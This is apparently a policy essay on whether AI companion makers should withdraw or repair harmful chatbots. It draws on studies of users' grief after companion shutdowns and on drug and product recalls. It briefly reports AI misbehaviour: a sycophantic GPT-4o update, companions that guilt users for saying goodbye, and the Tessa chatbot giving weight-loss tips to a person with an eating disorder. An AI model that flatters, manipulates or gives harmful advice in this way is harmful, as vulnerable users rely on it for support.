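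The timetable matters because repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If a company tests a harmless product once at the usual 5% level, it has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If it tests the accumulating data five times, the chance rises to about 14%. Medical researchers deal with this by requiring stronger evidence at early checks, and they often give the results to an independent committee that can stop the trial. An AI companion company could do the same, with a committee whose members own no shares in the company.

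Thresholds can also give companies a reason to cooperate. The psychologist Amy Orben and the computer scientist J. Nathan Matias propose a system called "minimum viable evidence", according to the University of Cambridge. Panels of experts or members of the public would decide how much evidence of harm is enough to start testing remedies. A company that obstructed independent research or hid its safety tests would face a lower threshold. This rule is sensible for trying out a repair or a limit on use, but it would be harder to defend for withdrawal, because users would lose the system as a result of the company's secrecy.

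### Whether harms and benefits can be added up

Some people will object to weighing some users' harm against others' benefit at all. The philosopher John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that adding up welfare across a society ignores that people are separate. A user who has a breakdown gains nothing from the comfort the system gives a thousand strangers, so it seems wrong to treat that comfort as making up for the breakdown.

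This is a strong objection to setting an exchange rate between comfort and crises. Someone who accepts it could still compare crises with crises, since those are harms of a similar size, and leave out lost comfort. In the example, that changes the answer over two years from repair to withdrawal. But a company that accepts the objection still has to weigh some people's interests against others', because withdrawing the product and leaving it alone both harm some users to protect others.

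It also matters whether the company can tell who is at risk. If every user faces the same small risk, each might reasonably accept it in return for the comfort. But if the company knows that nearly all the harm falls on people with few friends and a history of psychosis, the other users benefit at those people's expense. The company should then protect that group first, even if the totals look acceptable.

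### Who should hold the data

The company also controls most of the numbers that go into the decision. It can choose a low prior, an optimistic estimate for its repair and a high value for comfort, and outsiders can't check these numbers without its logs. Orben and Matias describe how this becomes a cycle in which companies leave safety research to university scientists who lack money and data, good evidence arrives late or never, and the companies then cite the lack of evidence when they resist regulation.

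The Food and Drug Administration could study 2.2 million patients because insurance claims recorded both which drug each patient took and who later came to harm. Nobody has both kinds of record for AI companions. The company knows how long each person talked and to which version, but not who ended up in hospital. Hospitals know who was admitted, but to find patients who had used a chatbot, Bergson's team had to search doctors' notes for any mention of one.

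An independent body, such as a public-health institute, could match users' account records to their medical records with their consent. Approved researchers would work on the data inside that body's systems. Companies would pay for this but would not choose the researchers or see results early. Independence will take some effort to arrange because experts in this field often have ties to the industry. For example, two members of Morrin's team declare OpenAI funding for other research.

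Privacy is a good reason to keep conversations from most researchers, since people tell AI companions things they have told nobody else. It is a weaker reason to withhold all data, because many analyses need only dates, hours of use and the model version, which a company could release without sharing any messages.

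## What losing a companion does to its users

A company that withdraws an AI companion to protect its users may harm some of the people who are attached to it. The worked decision used an assumed figure of 100 crises for a companion with a million users. Researchers have good evidence that people grieve when a companion disappears or changes, but nobody has measured how often the loss leads to a crisis.

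### Thirty disruptions compared

The broadest evidence comes from *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which identifies 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 when a company changed or ended a companion that people were already using. The paper sorts these "disruptions" into six types.

| Type | Events | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of an app, model or character | 11 | Soulmate closes |
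| Limits on how much people can chat, or how much history they keep | 7 | Chai shows only the last 14 days of chats |
| Limits on what people can chat about | 5 | ChatGPT sends sensitive conversations to another model |
| A different underlying model | 4 | OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update |
| Loss of one way to reach the companion | 2 | SpicyChat leaves Apple's app store |
| Removal of a feature | 1 | Replika drops erotic role-play |

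Safety or legal demands at least partly caused 15 of the 30 events. That category includes copyright claims and app-store rules, so some of the 15 had little to do with protecting users. Commercial reasons led to 11 events and ordinary product development to five, with one event counted twice.

Nineteen of the events had a clear date and a Reddit forum busy enough to study. For these, Do and colleagues collected about 7.1 million posts and comments, from 90 days before each event to 14 days after. They used software to classify each post or comment for signs of anxiety, stress, depression, suicidal thoughts and loneliness, and a word list to score how positive and how agitated the grief-related language was.

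They then used an interrupted time-series analysis, which extends the earlier trend to estimate what would have happened without the event. In simplified form:

*expected level = usual level + earlier trend + background changes + jump at the event + change in trend afterwards*

The background changes come from three forums, about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, that the event should not affect. If people on all of these forums became more anxious in the same week, the estimated effect of the disruption on anxiety would be smaller. The last two terms are the estimated effect.

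On average, the odds of a post expressing suicidal thoughts rose immediately by 11.5%, compared with 10.1% for anxiety and 5.8% for stress. Grief-related language became more agitated by 0.23 standard deviations. There was no clear average rise in depression or loneliness.

These are relative changes, and the absolute changes may be small. If 1% of a forum's posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, an 11.5% rise would mean about one more such post in every 900. The estimate for suicidal thoughts is also uncertain, with a plausible range from a 1% fall to a 25% rise.

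The extra stress faded by about 0.4% a day and at that rate would disappear in about 15 days. The researchers found no clear average trend in anxiety or suicidal expression during the two weeks they studied.

They also rated each disruption on four features that a company could assess before making a change:

| Feature | Events with it, of 30 | How reactions differed from those to other disruptions |
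|---|---|---|
| It removed or restricted something that supported the relationship | 22 | Higher odds of suicidal expression (46%), loneliness (35%), stress (12%) and depression (10%) at once; anxiety, depression and stress then fell faster |
| The company offered no practical help, such as exported chats or access to the old model | 22 | Higher odds of loneliness (49%) and depression (8%) at once, both of which then fell faster |
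| The company gave no adequate notice | 20 | No clear difference at once, but depression then grew by 1.4% a day relative to other events |
| It directly affected a vulnerable group, such as children or users of the mental-health chatbots Tessa and Yara | 9 | No clear difference |

The evidence is strongest for the differences in suicidal expression and loneliness. For the other immediate differences, the plausible range includes zero, which isn't surprising with only 19 events.

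The first feature mattered for the most outcomes, and a change can have this feature even if the app stays open. All five limits on what people could chat about had it, but neither of the two changes that removed a way to reach the companion did. A company that restricts a companion because withdrawing it seems too harsh may therefore cause some of the same distress.

Forum posts alone can't establish a diagnosis, though. Someone who writes that their companion "died" is using the language of bereavement, and software may classify the post as more serious than a clinician would. The share of distressed posts can also rise because upset people come to the forum while contented ones stay away, or fall because the most upset people leave.

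Do and colleagues included events in which users lost access to a companion, but they included other changes only if there was a record of users reacting badly. This leaves out updates that nobody minded, so the average effect they found is probably larger than that of a typical change. They also didn't test whether people react differently to changes made for safety, and they couldn't count the people such changes protected.

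### Replika in 2023

In February 2023, after Italy's data-protection regulator acted against Replika, the app's maker, Luka, removed erotic role-play worldwide without warning. Companions that had flirted with users the day before now answered, "let's change the subject". Users described heartbreak and sexual rejection, and moderators of a Reddit forum posted links to suicide-prevention hotlines. On March 24, Luka let people who had signed up before February return to the earlier version.

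*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and their share stayed above its earlier level for nearly a month. The removal is the likely cause, because there was no similar rise at the same time in 2022 or after another Replika update.

Posts containing phrases such as "I want to die" or "I feel alone" rose from 4 to 63. Their share of posts, a better measure because people were posting four times as much, rose from 0.13% to 0.65%. Two of the researchers also read 100 posts that seemed to concern serious problems such as depression. Only 34 explicitly described a mental-health struggle, but 32 linked one to the changes in Replika. The distress was real, but a software count can greatly overstate how many people were in serious trouble.

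Some of the anger was about money, since people had paid for the feature they lost, and posts mentioning a refund went from 3 to 321. Other users described something much closer to bereavement. Travis Butterworth, a Replika user in Denver, said that the worst part was isolation and asked, "How do I tell anyone around me about how I'm grieving?" Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023) reports that Butterworth met a woman mourning her own chatbot while he was looking for an explanation online, and they began texting.

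Users may mourn a companion even when an update improves it. In an experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, 302 people who used AI companions imagined an update and rated, on a 100-point scale, how much they would mourn the original. The average was 14 if nothing changed, 21 if the companion became better at understanding language, and 40 if it could also love hundreds of other users at once. The participants only imagined these updates, but a company that repairs a companion shouldn't assume that its users will welcome a better model.

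### Soulmate and Moxie

Soulmate and Moxie closed for business reasons, so their users were distressed by losing a companion, not by hearing that it was dangerous.

Soulmate's maker announced about a week ahead that the companion app would close. Jaime Banks, a researcher, got ethics approval for a study within about 24 hours, according to Scientific American, and collected written answers from 58 users around the time of the shutdown. Many described the loss as a death, sometimes literally, and tried to recreate their companion on another platform. The users who volunteered were probably among the most attached, so their answers can't show how a typical user felt.

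Moxie was a $799 robot for children aged five to ten, including neurodivergent children. Longreads (2026) notes that such robots may help children practice social skills. Moxie depended on online services run by its maker, Embodied, which ran out of money when a funding round collapsed. Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’* describes videos of confused, crying children saying goodbye to their robots, while some customers demanded refunds.

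Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues (2026), in *Rip Moxie*, studied Embodied's announcements and families' reactions online. They found that Embodied had no structured way of ending the relationship, which left parents to deal with both the technical and the emotional problems. Yet the comparison of 30 disruptions rates Moxie as having adequate notice and practical help, because Embodied announced the closure and released OpenMoxie, a project meant to keep the robot's basic functions working. This yes-or-no rating evidently misses a lot of what families go through.

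### Character.AI's ban for under-18s

Character.AI announced its ban on October 29, 2025, and said it would take full effect by November 25. Fortune (2025) reported that the two-hour daily limit would shrink in the weeks before then. The company also promised teenagers other ways to use its characters, such as making videos and stories.

A bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley warned that losing the chatbots could put some children at risk of self-harm or suicide, and asked the state to issue a public service announcement. The company said it had consulted experts in teen online safety and was introducing the ban slowly (KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*).

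There is little evidence about what happened to these teenagers. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) calls the ban much needed but reports that several users described it as "absolute hell". It also reports very little discussion on Reddit of safety measures aimed at minors. Reddit is therefore a poor place to look for the ban's effects, and it is not very reassuring that the comparison of disruptions found no clear difference for vulnerable groups.

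Because the ban applied only to users under 18 and took full effect around November 25, researchers could use hospital records to compare mental-health crises among 16- and 17-year-olds with those among 18- and 19-year-olds before and after that date. They might detect a large effect if enough teenagers in one area had used the app, but they would not detect a small one. Any teenagers whom Character.AI had misclassified as adults would also make an effect harder to detect.

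### What softens the loss

In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, summarized by Do and colleagues, people felt less loss when they were warned before an immersive AI interaction ended, particularly if they were strongly attached. The same may not be true of losing a companion of two years. If the product is dangerous, advance notice also gives people more time to use it. Character.AI dealt with this by limiting use during the notice period, which seems sensible, but nobody has tested whether gradual limits make the end easier or just prolong the distress.

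Users also expect to mourn less if they can return to the old version of their companion. De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users to imagine that an update had made their companion cold. The average mourning score was 51 if the change was permanent and 39 if the company offered to restore the old version. The second score is still far above the 8 reported when nothing had changed and the company made no such offer.

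The hope of getting a companion back can keep people from moving on. Poonsiriwong and colleagues used an AI model to pick out about 87,000 Reddit posts that might concern the end of a companion, then closely read around 800. People who thought the change to their companion was reversible tended to keep trying to fix it. One user kept loading saved conversations into a chatbot, only for the companion to "glitch, and die again", and wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain".

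These two findings are compatible because the company in the experiment offered the old version, while many people on Reddit were hoping for a return that nobody had promised. A company should offer a way back only if it means to honor the offer, and otherwise say plainly that the change is permanent. A company that withdraws a companion because it is dangerous usually can't offer the old version without putting users at risk again.

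Exported chats let people keep a record of something that mattered to them, but can also help them rebuild the companion on a site with fewer safeguards. Do and colleagues found less loneliness after disruptions that came with practical help, but they counted exports, refunds, farewells, crisis resources and continued access to an old model as the same kind of help. Their result can't show which of these worked. A company could still reasonably offer exports in a format that people can read easily.

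Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose four principles for ending a companion:

- **Closure:** make the ending explicit and let users choose it where possible.
- **Restoration:** leave room for mourning, then help people turn to the rest of their lives.
- **Practice:** present role-play as rehearsal for human relationships, clearly marked as fiction.
- **Relatedness:** encourage users to contact the people they know.

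One proposed companion is drawn as a cloud, which nobody expects to last forever. After a user manages to contact a friend, it suggests that their conversations could come to an end. Recommendations for companies include assessing the likely distress before a change, running old and new models side by side for a while, and letting a companion acknowledge in conversation that it will soon shut down.

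Nobody has tested these designs on users. The strongest support for the first principle is that people who ended the relationship themselves seemed to find more closure, but they may have been readier to leave. A company could still give users some control over the ending by letting each choose a last day within the notice period. It should check any farewell script carefully, since some companions already make users feel guilty for saying an ordinary goodbye.

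The other principles assume that users have people to turn to. The researchers acknowledge that some don't, including people who feel safe discussing their gender or sexuality only with a chatbot. For them, a message suggesting they call a friend may be useless or even cruel. Human support, such as a staffed helpline during the closure, would make more sense. No separate evidence shows that crisis support reduces harm after a withdrawal, but offering it is unlikely to hurt anyone, so a company shouldn't wait for proof.

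### Keeping retired models

A company can correct a mistaken withdrawal only if it still has the model. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that preserving the weights of released models, as Anthropic has promised to do, lets the company make them available again. Anthropic's reasons include the loss to users who value a particular model and, most speculatively, the possibility that models have morally relevant preferences or experiences affected by their retirement. Anthropic therefore interviews models before retiring them and records their preferences, without promising to act on them. It kept Claude Opus 3 available after retiring it and gave it a place to publish essays. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* doesn't promise continued access to other models, because the cost of keeping models available rises with each one. Preserving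 weights is cheaper and makes withdrawal less final. But to bring back a particular companion, a company would also need its character description and the memories stored for that user.

### Two readings of grief

Users' grief can look like a reason to keep a companion running, because it shows how much they value it, or like a symptom of the emotional dependence that critics complain about. Knox and colleagues list the risk that the maker will shut the product down as one of a companion's harmful traits. On this view, the company that encouraged the attachment is partly to blame for the pain users feel when it withdraws the companion.

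Users' grief at losing a companion can't by itself show whether it was helping or harming them. When De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users how much they would mourn various losses, the average was 64 out of 100 for their Replika and 75 for a pet. Grief for a pet doesn't imply that the pet was bad for its owner, but people can also suffer when they lose something that was harming them. KQED reports that Sewell Setzer became despondent after his mother took away his phone. After his death, she interpreted his state as a mixture of withdrawal and grief, but nobody can now establish how much of each there was.

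As with the #Keep4o protest, better evidence would be data on how former users are doing months later, including whether they are lonelier than before. The comparison of 30 disruptions can't show that because it stops after two weeks.

Both readings give a company reason to avoid a sudden withdrawal when it safely can, because existing users will suffer either way. If the attachment is itself harmful, every new user adds to the damage. Even if it isn't, keeping a companion running may only postpone the loss, since companies also close companions when money runs out. A company with serious doubts about a companion should therefore follow Public Citizen's advice to admit no new users while it is investigating. It should also plan the closure before it knows whether it will need one.

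## Drugs and household goods withdrawn after harm

Makers of drugs and household goods have been deciding whether to withdraw harmful products for much longer than AI companies have. Their records show what they knew when they acted and what happened to their customers afterwards.

### Vioxx

People with arthritis took Vioxx (rofecoxib) because it was gentler on the stomach than older painkillers. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in May 1999. Kweder, a senior FDA official, told the Senate in 2004 that about 5,000 patients had taken the drug in the original studies, which showed no increased risk of heart attack or stroke.

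Merck, the maker of Vioxx, then ran a larger trial called VIGOR, in which about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either Vioxx or an older painkiller, naproxen. Ulcers, bleeding and similar problems were about half as common with Vioxx. But 20 people taking Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 4 taking naproxen. That is 0.74 heart attacks for every 100 people treated with Vioxx for a year, compared with 0.15 for naproxen.

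Vioxx might have caused heart attacks, or naproxen might have prevented them, as aspirin does. Merck preferred the second explanation. The trial couldn't settle the question because it had no placebo group. Kweder said that a placebo would have left people with rheumatoid arthritis in intolerable pain.

For Merck's explanation to account for the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004) combined several observational studies and estimated that it prevents about 14%. On that estimate, people taking Vioxx would still have had far more heart attacks than people taking neither drug:

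*5 × 0.86 = 4.3 times as many*

The true figure could have been much lower, since 24 heart attacks are too few for a precise estimate.

The published report of VIGOR also left out three of the 20 heart attacks. Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005) wrote in *Expression of Concern*, a notice from the journal that had published the trial, that at least two of the report's authors had known about them four and a half months before publication. Including them raised the risk only from 4.25 to 5 times the risk with naproxen. They mattered more for the claim that the danger was largely confined to people who should already have been taking aspirin for their hearts, which would have reassured most users. The FDA made the updated figures public in 2001, but what the authors had known came out only through a subpoena in the lawsuits against Merck.

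The FDA's advisers discussed the risk in February 2001, and the agency added it to the label in April 2002. *Failing the Public Health* (Topol, 2004) describes Topol's call in August 2001 for a trial designed to measure the danger to the heart, but nobody ran one. Meanwhile, Merck was spending more than $100 million a year on advertising to consumers. Kweder defended the agency by pointing out that later studies disagreed and that a placebo-controlled trial in Alzheimer's disease had found no added risk after 14 months.

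*Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial*, by Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, reports on a trial designed to test whether Vioxx stopped polyps from growing back in the colon. Forty-six of the 1,287 people taking Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or other event caused by a blood clot, compared with 26 of the 1,299 taking a placebo, or rates of 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patient-years. Merck withdrew the drug on September 30, 2004, nearly four years after VIGOR was published. The company said it believed it could have kept selling Vioxx with a new label, but patients had alternatives, in a statement quoted in Healio's *Merck recalls rofecoxib due to increased cardiovascular risk*.

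Merck and the FDA could have known much sooner. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* pooled the trials available by the end of 2000 and found that heart attacks were 2.3 times as common with Vioxx. The ratio did not clearly depend on the comparison drug. A 2009 analysis of 30 trials also concluded that the warning signs had come early. Merck called the analysis's methods flawed, and MDedge reported that all the researchers behind it were or had been consultants for people suing the company.

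Ordinary medical records might also have revealed the danger. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, studied British patients who had taken Vioxx and later had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure. They compared each patient's prescriptions in the three months before the event with those in earlier periods. Two years after launch, the data showed a risk almost four times as high while people were taking the drug. That figure is probably too high, because use of a new drug grows every month, which makes a prescription more likely in a recent period than in an earlier one. A second method, which compared patients with similar people, found a much smaller increase (18% over the whole period) and needed three years to detect it.

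The delay exposed many people to the risk, since more than 80 million had taken Vioxx. In the polyp trial, the drug caused about 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients. Topol used that rate to estimate that there may have been tens of thousands of victims. Moslemzadeh and colleagues mention a possible 1.3 million, but this assumes that ordinary users took the drug for as long as the trial's patients did, up to three years.

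Early results from the trial that led to Vioxx's withdrawal suggested that cardiovascular risk rose only after 18 months of use, which implied that brief use did not raise it. The final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), followed patients for at least a year after they stopped taking the drug and did not find this delay. Its results fit a risk that rises early in treatment and stays raised for a year after the last dose.

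### Lotronex and Tysabri

Lotronex (alosetron) treats women with irritable bowel syndrome whose main symptom is diarrhea. The FDA approved it in February 2000, and its maker withdrew it that November. According to the FDA's *Lotronex (alosetron hydrochloride) Information*, there had been at least 49 reports of ischemic colitis, in which a lack of blood damages the intestine, and 21 reports of serious complications of constipation. Some of these patients died.

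Reports kept arriving after sales had stopped. By March 2002, the FDA had 113 reports of serious constipation and 84 of ischemic colitis, which together included four deaths. Some people presumably reported old cases, perhaps because of the publicity. The number of reports when a company has to decide may therefore be much too low.

Many patients wanted Lotronex back. AccessWDUN's *FDA panel considers patients' pleas to bring back risky bowel drug* (2002) describes Corey Miller, an Atlanta architect who had raced from pharmacy to pharmacy to stockpile it. *FDA Advisory Committee for Lotronex* (Roberts, 2002) presents a patient group's survey of 485 current and former users, of whom 59% reported no side effects and 1% reported ischemic colitis. Although the survey could not include anyone the drug had killed, its rate of colitis was higher than the FDA's estimate of one woman in 350 over six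 months.

The FDA let Lotronex return in June 2002. It was the first time the agency had allowed back a drug withdrawn for safety reasons, according to BioCentury's *FDA finds a way for Lotronex* (2002). An official said there had been a lot of pressure not to do it, but demand from patients was strong. FDA's *Lotronex Tablets (alosetron hydrochloride)* sets out the conditions:

- Only women with severe symptoms that had lasted at least six months, and that other treatments had not helped, should take it.
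- Doctors had to enroll in a program and state that they could diagnose and manage the complications.
- Each patient had to sign an agreement saying that she understood the risks.
- Doctors had to put a sticker on every prescription so that pharmacists could see they were enrolled.
- Patients had to stop at once if they became constipated, and after four weeks if the drug wasn't working.

The FDA did not know which patients were most likely to be harmed, so it limited the drug to those with the most to gain. It warned that patients might still die and called the informed patient "the definitive decision-maker" on whether the benefit was worth the risk. People who think adults should choose their own risks would like that wording, but the agency allowed the choice only to women who were already very ill.

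In August 2000, Public Citizen, the consumer group that now wants to keep companion chatbots away from minors, petitioned for the withdrawal of Lotronex. It later opposed the drug's return to the market because it considered the new program too lax and because the drug's maker would run the program.

The FDA loosened the restrictions in 2016 and, according to *A Review of Pharmacologic and Non-Pharmacologic Therapies*, removed them in 2023. It noted that reports of harm had been stable since 2002. Stable reports are weak evidence by themselves because fewer people were taking the drug, but insurance and medical data from 2016 to 2020 also showed a rate of colitis in line with the drug's label.

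Tysabri (natalizumab), a drug for multiple sclerosis, was off the market for a shorter time. The FDA approved it in November 2004, when about 1,100 patients with the disease had taken it for at least a year, according to FDA (2005). None of them had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a rare and often fatal brain infection. In February 2005 its maker suspended sales after two cases of PML, one of them fatal. A third patient, who had taken the drug for Crohn's disease, also turned out to have died of PML. The Medical Letter puts the total at three cases in about 3,000 patients. At that rate, a group of 1,100 patients has about a one-in-three chance of having no cases, so the earlier studies could easily have missed the danger.

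Doctors then re-examined people who had taken part in the trials and found no more cases, according to FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab*. Patients asked for the drug at a public hearing in March 2006, and it returned to the market that summer. Katz, an FDA official, said in a later presentation that the drug was generally for people who could not tolerate other treatments or had not responded well enough to them. Doctors, infusion centers and patients had to register. According to Drug Topics, each patient needed a brain scan first, so that doctors could later tell PML from multiple sclerosis, and then regular check-ups. FDAnews (2006) reported that the agency expected more deaths.

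More patients did develop PML, and by early 2012 there had been about 200 cases among nearly 100,000 patients. But following so many patients had helped doctors learn who was at risk, including people who carried a particular virus, had taken certain other drugs, or had been on Tysabri for more than two years. They could then steer those people to other treatments.

### The antidepressant warning

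In October 2004 the FDA ordered its strongest type of warning, a box on the label, for antidepressants given to children and adolescents. It later extended the warning to young adults. *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians* reports that in short trials, young people taking antidepressants were 1.95 times as likely as those taking a placebo to have suicidal thoughts or behavior. The rates were roughly 4% and 2%. *Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors and suicidality in children and young adults* reports that there were no suicides in those trials.

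The FDA wanted its antidepressant warning to make doctors watch young patients more closely. *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (2024), a review led by Stephen Soumerai of Harvard, argues that the warning frightened people away from treatment instead. The review found 34 studies, of which 11 met its standards for research design. According to The Hospitalist's summary of the results, visits to doctors for depression fell by 20% to 40%, antidepressant use fell by 20% to 50%, and suicides and poisonings with psychiatric drugs rose abruptly. Only one study had examined whether doctors monitored patients more closely, according to HMP Global Learning Network, so twenty years later there was still hardly any evidence on whether the warning had done what the FDA wanted.

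In an earlier analysis, described by Psychiatric News, Soumerai and colleagues compared suicide deaths among Americans aged 10 to 24 in 1990–2002 and 2005–2017. The rate had been falling before the warning and rose after it. But the later period also included a severe recession and the spread of smartphones, and national totals can't show whether the young people who died had gone without treatment.

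Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry (2020), in *Duty to Warn*, consider the warning justified because randomized trials found the risk, and they think the evidence that the warning led to more suicides is poor. The dispute continues. In October 2026, Pies (2026), writing with George Dawson in *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?*, concluded that the drugs seem to protect adults overall and don't increase deaths by suicide among younger people. The same month, Britain's medicines regulator (MHRA, 2026) announced stronger safety information for patients. This includes a card about suicidal behavior that pharmacies could stock before it appears in medicine packs, according to *Pharmacies could stock antidepressant suicidal behaviour warnings* (Marshall, 2026).

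Both sides may be partly right. Antidepressants could cause suicidal thoughts in a few young people in the first weeks of treatment, and a warning about this could still leave a larger number with untreated depression. Good evidence shows that treatment fell after the warning, but it is much less certain that the fall caused deaths.

This is a reason to be more careful about adding a warning on suspicion alone. A notice that a companion is software probably does little harm, but one saying that it may increase suicidal thoughts could frighten someone who has nobody else to talk to. The company should test that second warning on some users first and check whether they find other help. The comparison is imperfect because antidepressants, unlike most companions, had passed trials showing that they work, at least in adults.

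### A baby sleeper and a phone

Fisher-Price began selling the Rock 'n Play Sleeper in 2009. It held a baby at an angle of about 30 degrees, although pediatricians advised parents to put babies to sleep on a firm, flat surface. By 2011, regulators in Australia and Canada had objected to selling it as a place to sleep.

The Fisher-Price sleeper stayed on sale in the United States for another eight years. On April 5, 2019, Fisher-Price and the US Consumer Product Safety Commission told parents to stop using it once a baby was three months old or could roll over, and mentioned ten deaths. Within days, the magazine Consumer Reports linked the sleeper to at least 32 deaths and the American Academy of Pediatrics called for a recall. Fisher-Price recalled all 4.7 million sleepers on April 12.

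As with suicides among chatbot users, the deaths alone could not show that the product was the cause, because more than 3,000 American babies die suddenly and unexpectedly each year. Better evidence came after the recall, when researchers working for the commission tested how babies move and breathe in inclined sleepers and found that none of the designs they tested was safe for sleep. Even without that study, a moderate suspicion should have been enough for Fisher-Price to act, because its product went against standard medical advice and parents could easily use a flat crib instead.

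The recall also failed to reach everyone. By January 2023, reported deaths had risen to about 100, including at least eight that occurred after the recall. Fisher-Price said it could not confirm the circumstances of some of the deaths.

Samsung acted much faster with the Galaxy Note 7, a phone it released on August 19, 2016. Two weeks later, after 35 reports of overheating, it stopped sales and offered to replace about 2.5 million phones. It blamed batteries from one supplier and used another supplier's batteries in the replacements. Some of the replacements caught fire too. In early October, one began smoking on a plane in Kentucky before takeoff, and on October 11 Samsung ended production.

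Samsung later tested about 200,000 phones and found that the two suppliers' batteries had different defects. Its first diagnosis had been right about the original batteries, but it had not tested the new ones well enough before giving them to customers. Samsung also sent software updates that limited or blocked charging on phones that customers had kept. Fisher-Price had no similar way to disable sleepers that were still in people's homes.

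### Why the delays differed

| Product | First warning | Main action | Delay | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vioxx | Heart attacks in VIGOR, published November 2000 | Withdrawal, September 2004 | Nearly 4 years | Merck did not bring it back |
| Lotronex | Reports of bowel damage, by August 2000 | Withdrawal, November 2000 | At least 3 months | Return with restrictions, 2002 |
| Tysabri | Brain infections, February 2005 | Withdrawal, February 2005 | Less than a month | Return with restrictions, 2006 |
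| Antidepressants for young people | FDA advisory, 2003 | Boxed warning, October 2004 | About a year | Less treatment; disputed effect on suicides |
| Rock 'n Play | Foreign regulators' objections, by 2011 | Recall, April 2019 | About 8 years | More deaths after the recall |
| Galaxy Note 7 | Overheating, late August 2016 | Replacement offer, September 2016 | About a week | Replacements failed; production ended in October |

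The companies acted fastest when the harm rarely had other causes. Phones don't normally catch fire, and PML is so rare that two cases among a few thousand patients were alarming. Heart attacks are common in older people with arthritis, so Merck could argue for years about whether Vioxx caused them. Vioxx earned Merck more than $2.5 billion a year, but Samsung also gave up one of its most important products, so money alone doesn't explain the pattern.

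Most of the harms that people attribute to AI companions are also common among people who don't use them, so a company that waits for an obvious increase will probably wait as long as Merck did. Moslemzadeh and colleagues note that voluntary reports are especially bad at revealing an increase in a common illness, and disproportionality ratios are calculated from the same reports. An AI company therefore needs to look for harm deliberately, more than a phone maker does.

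### How far the comparison holds

A 25-milligram tablet of Vioxx was the same in 2004 as in 1999, so the polyp trial of 2,586 people could provide evidence about the risk to 80 million others. An AI companion may have changed several times before anyone finishes studying it. The polyp trial was designed to treat people for three years, whereas GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT for about 21 months, and OpenAI updated it during that time. A long trial can still show how years with a flattering or clingy companion affect people, because those traits can persist when the model changes, but it can't show whether last week's update is safe.

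AI companions also differ between users, and users decide how long to talk to them. Drugs affect people differently too, but a doctor chooses the dose. The restrictions on Lotronex and Tysabri relied on doctors to select patients and notice early symptoms, and nobody does this for users of a companion app. A company could ask users to confirm that they understand the risks and require a check-up after three months, but it would mostly have to rely on what users told it.

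Whether patients had a substitute made a large difference in these cases. Merck withdrew Vioxx partly because other painkillers existed, and Lotronex returned to the market partly because nothing else worked for some patients. Another app may not be a substitute for someone attached to a particular companion, but a new user can choose a different one without losing anything. This supports Claypool's advice to stop admitting new users. The company could keep a suspect companion available to existing users under strict conditions, as the FDA did with Lotronex.

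Those conditions would have to differ for each kind of harm. The FDA could limit Lotronex to the sickest patients because they had the most to gain and seemed no more likely than others to be harmed. With AI companions, the loneliest users may have the most to gain and also be in the most danger. A company that copied the Lotronex rule without checking for this could offer its riskiest product only to the people it is most likely to hurt. Tysabri is a better model because doctors followed the patients who took it and learned which patients should not take it.

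The drug cases give only limited support to Bernstein's proposal to regulate AI companions like drugs. Vioxx, Lotronex and Tysabri had all passed the kind of approval she wants for companions, and their worst dangers became clear afterwards. Moslemzadeh and colleagues estimate that about 4% of new drugs are eventually withdrawn because of serious side effects that earlier trials missed. Approval may well have kept worse drugs off the market, but these cases can't show that. They more strongly support studying products after launch, which a companion's maker can do more cheaply than Merck could because it has the chat logs.

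After VIGOR, it was fairly clear which study would have settled the argument, and Merck had the money to run it. The equivalent for an AI companion is a trial comparing the product with a less clingy version or with delayed access. A company that explains away its first bad result should have to start such a trial at once and give outside researchers all the data, including any cases it thinks don't count. It should also stop advertising the product until the results are in.

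Companies that would rather repair an AI companion than withdraw it could release a repair that fails, as Samsung did with its replacement phones. A faulty repair could reach every user overnight, because companies can update companions remotely, as carmakers do with vehicle software. Samsung learned of its failure within weeks because the replacement phones caught fire. A failed repair to a companion may give no such sign, which is another reason to keep limits on use until outsiders have tested the repair.

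## Software and AI products pulled or changed after harm

Companies that can update a product remotely don't always respond quickly to warnings. In the best-known software cases, an effective response came between a few days and about seven years after the first warning, so engineering rarely caused the delay.

### Tessa, Yara and TikTok's rewards

The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, took down its chatbot Tessa on May 30, 2023, less than a day after receiving screenshots from Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Tessa had given Maxwell weight-loss tips, which can make eating disorders worse.

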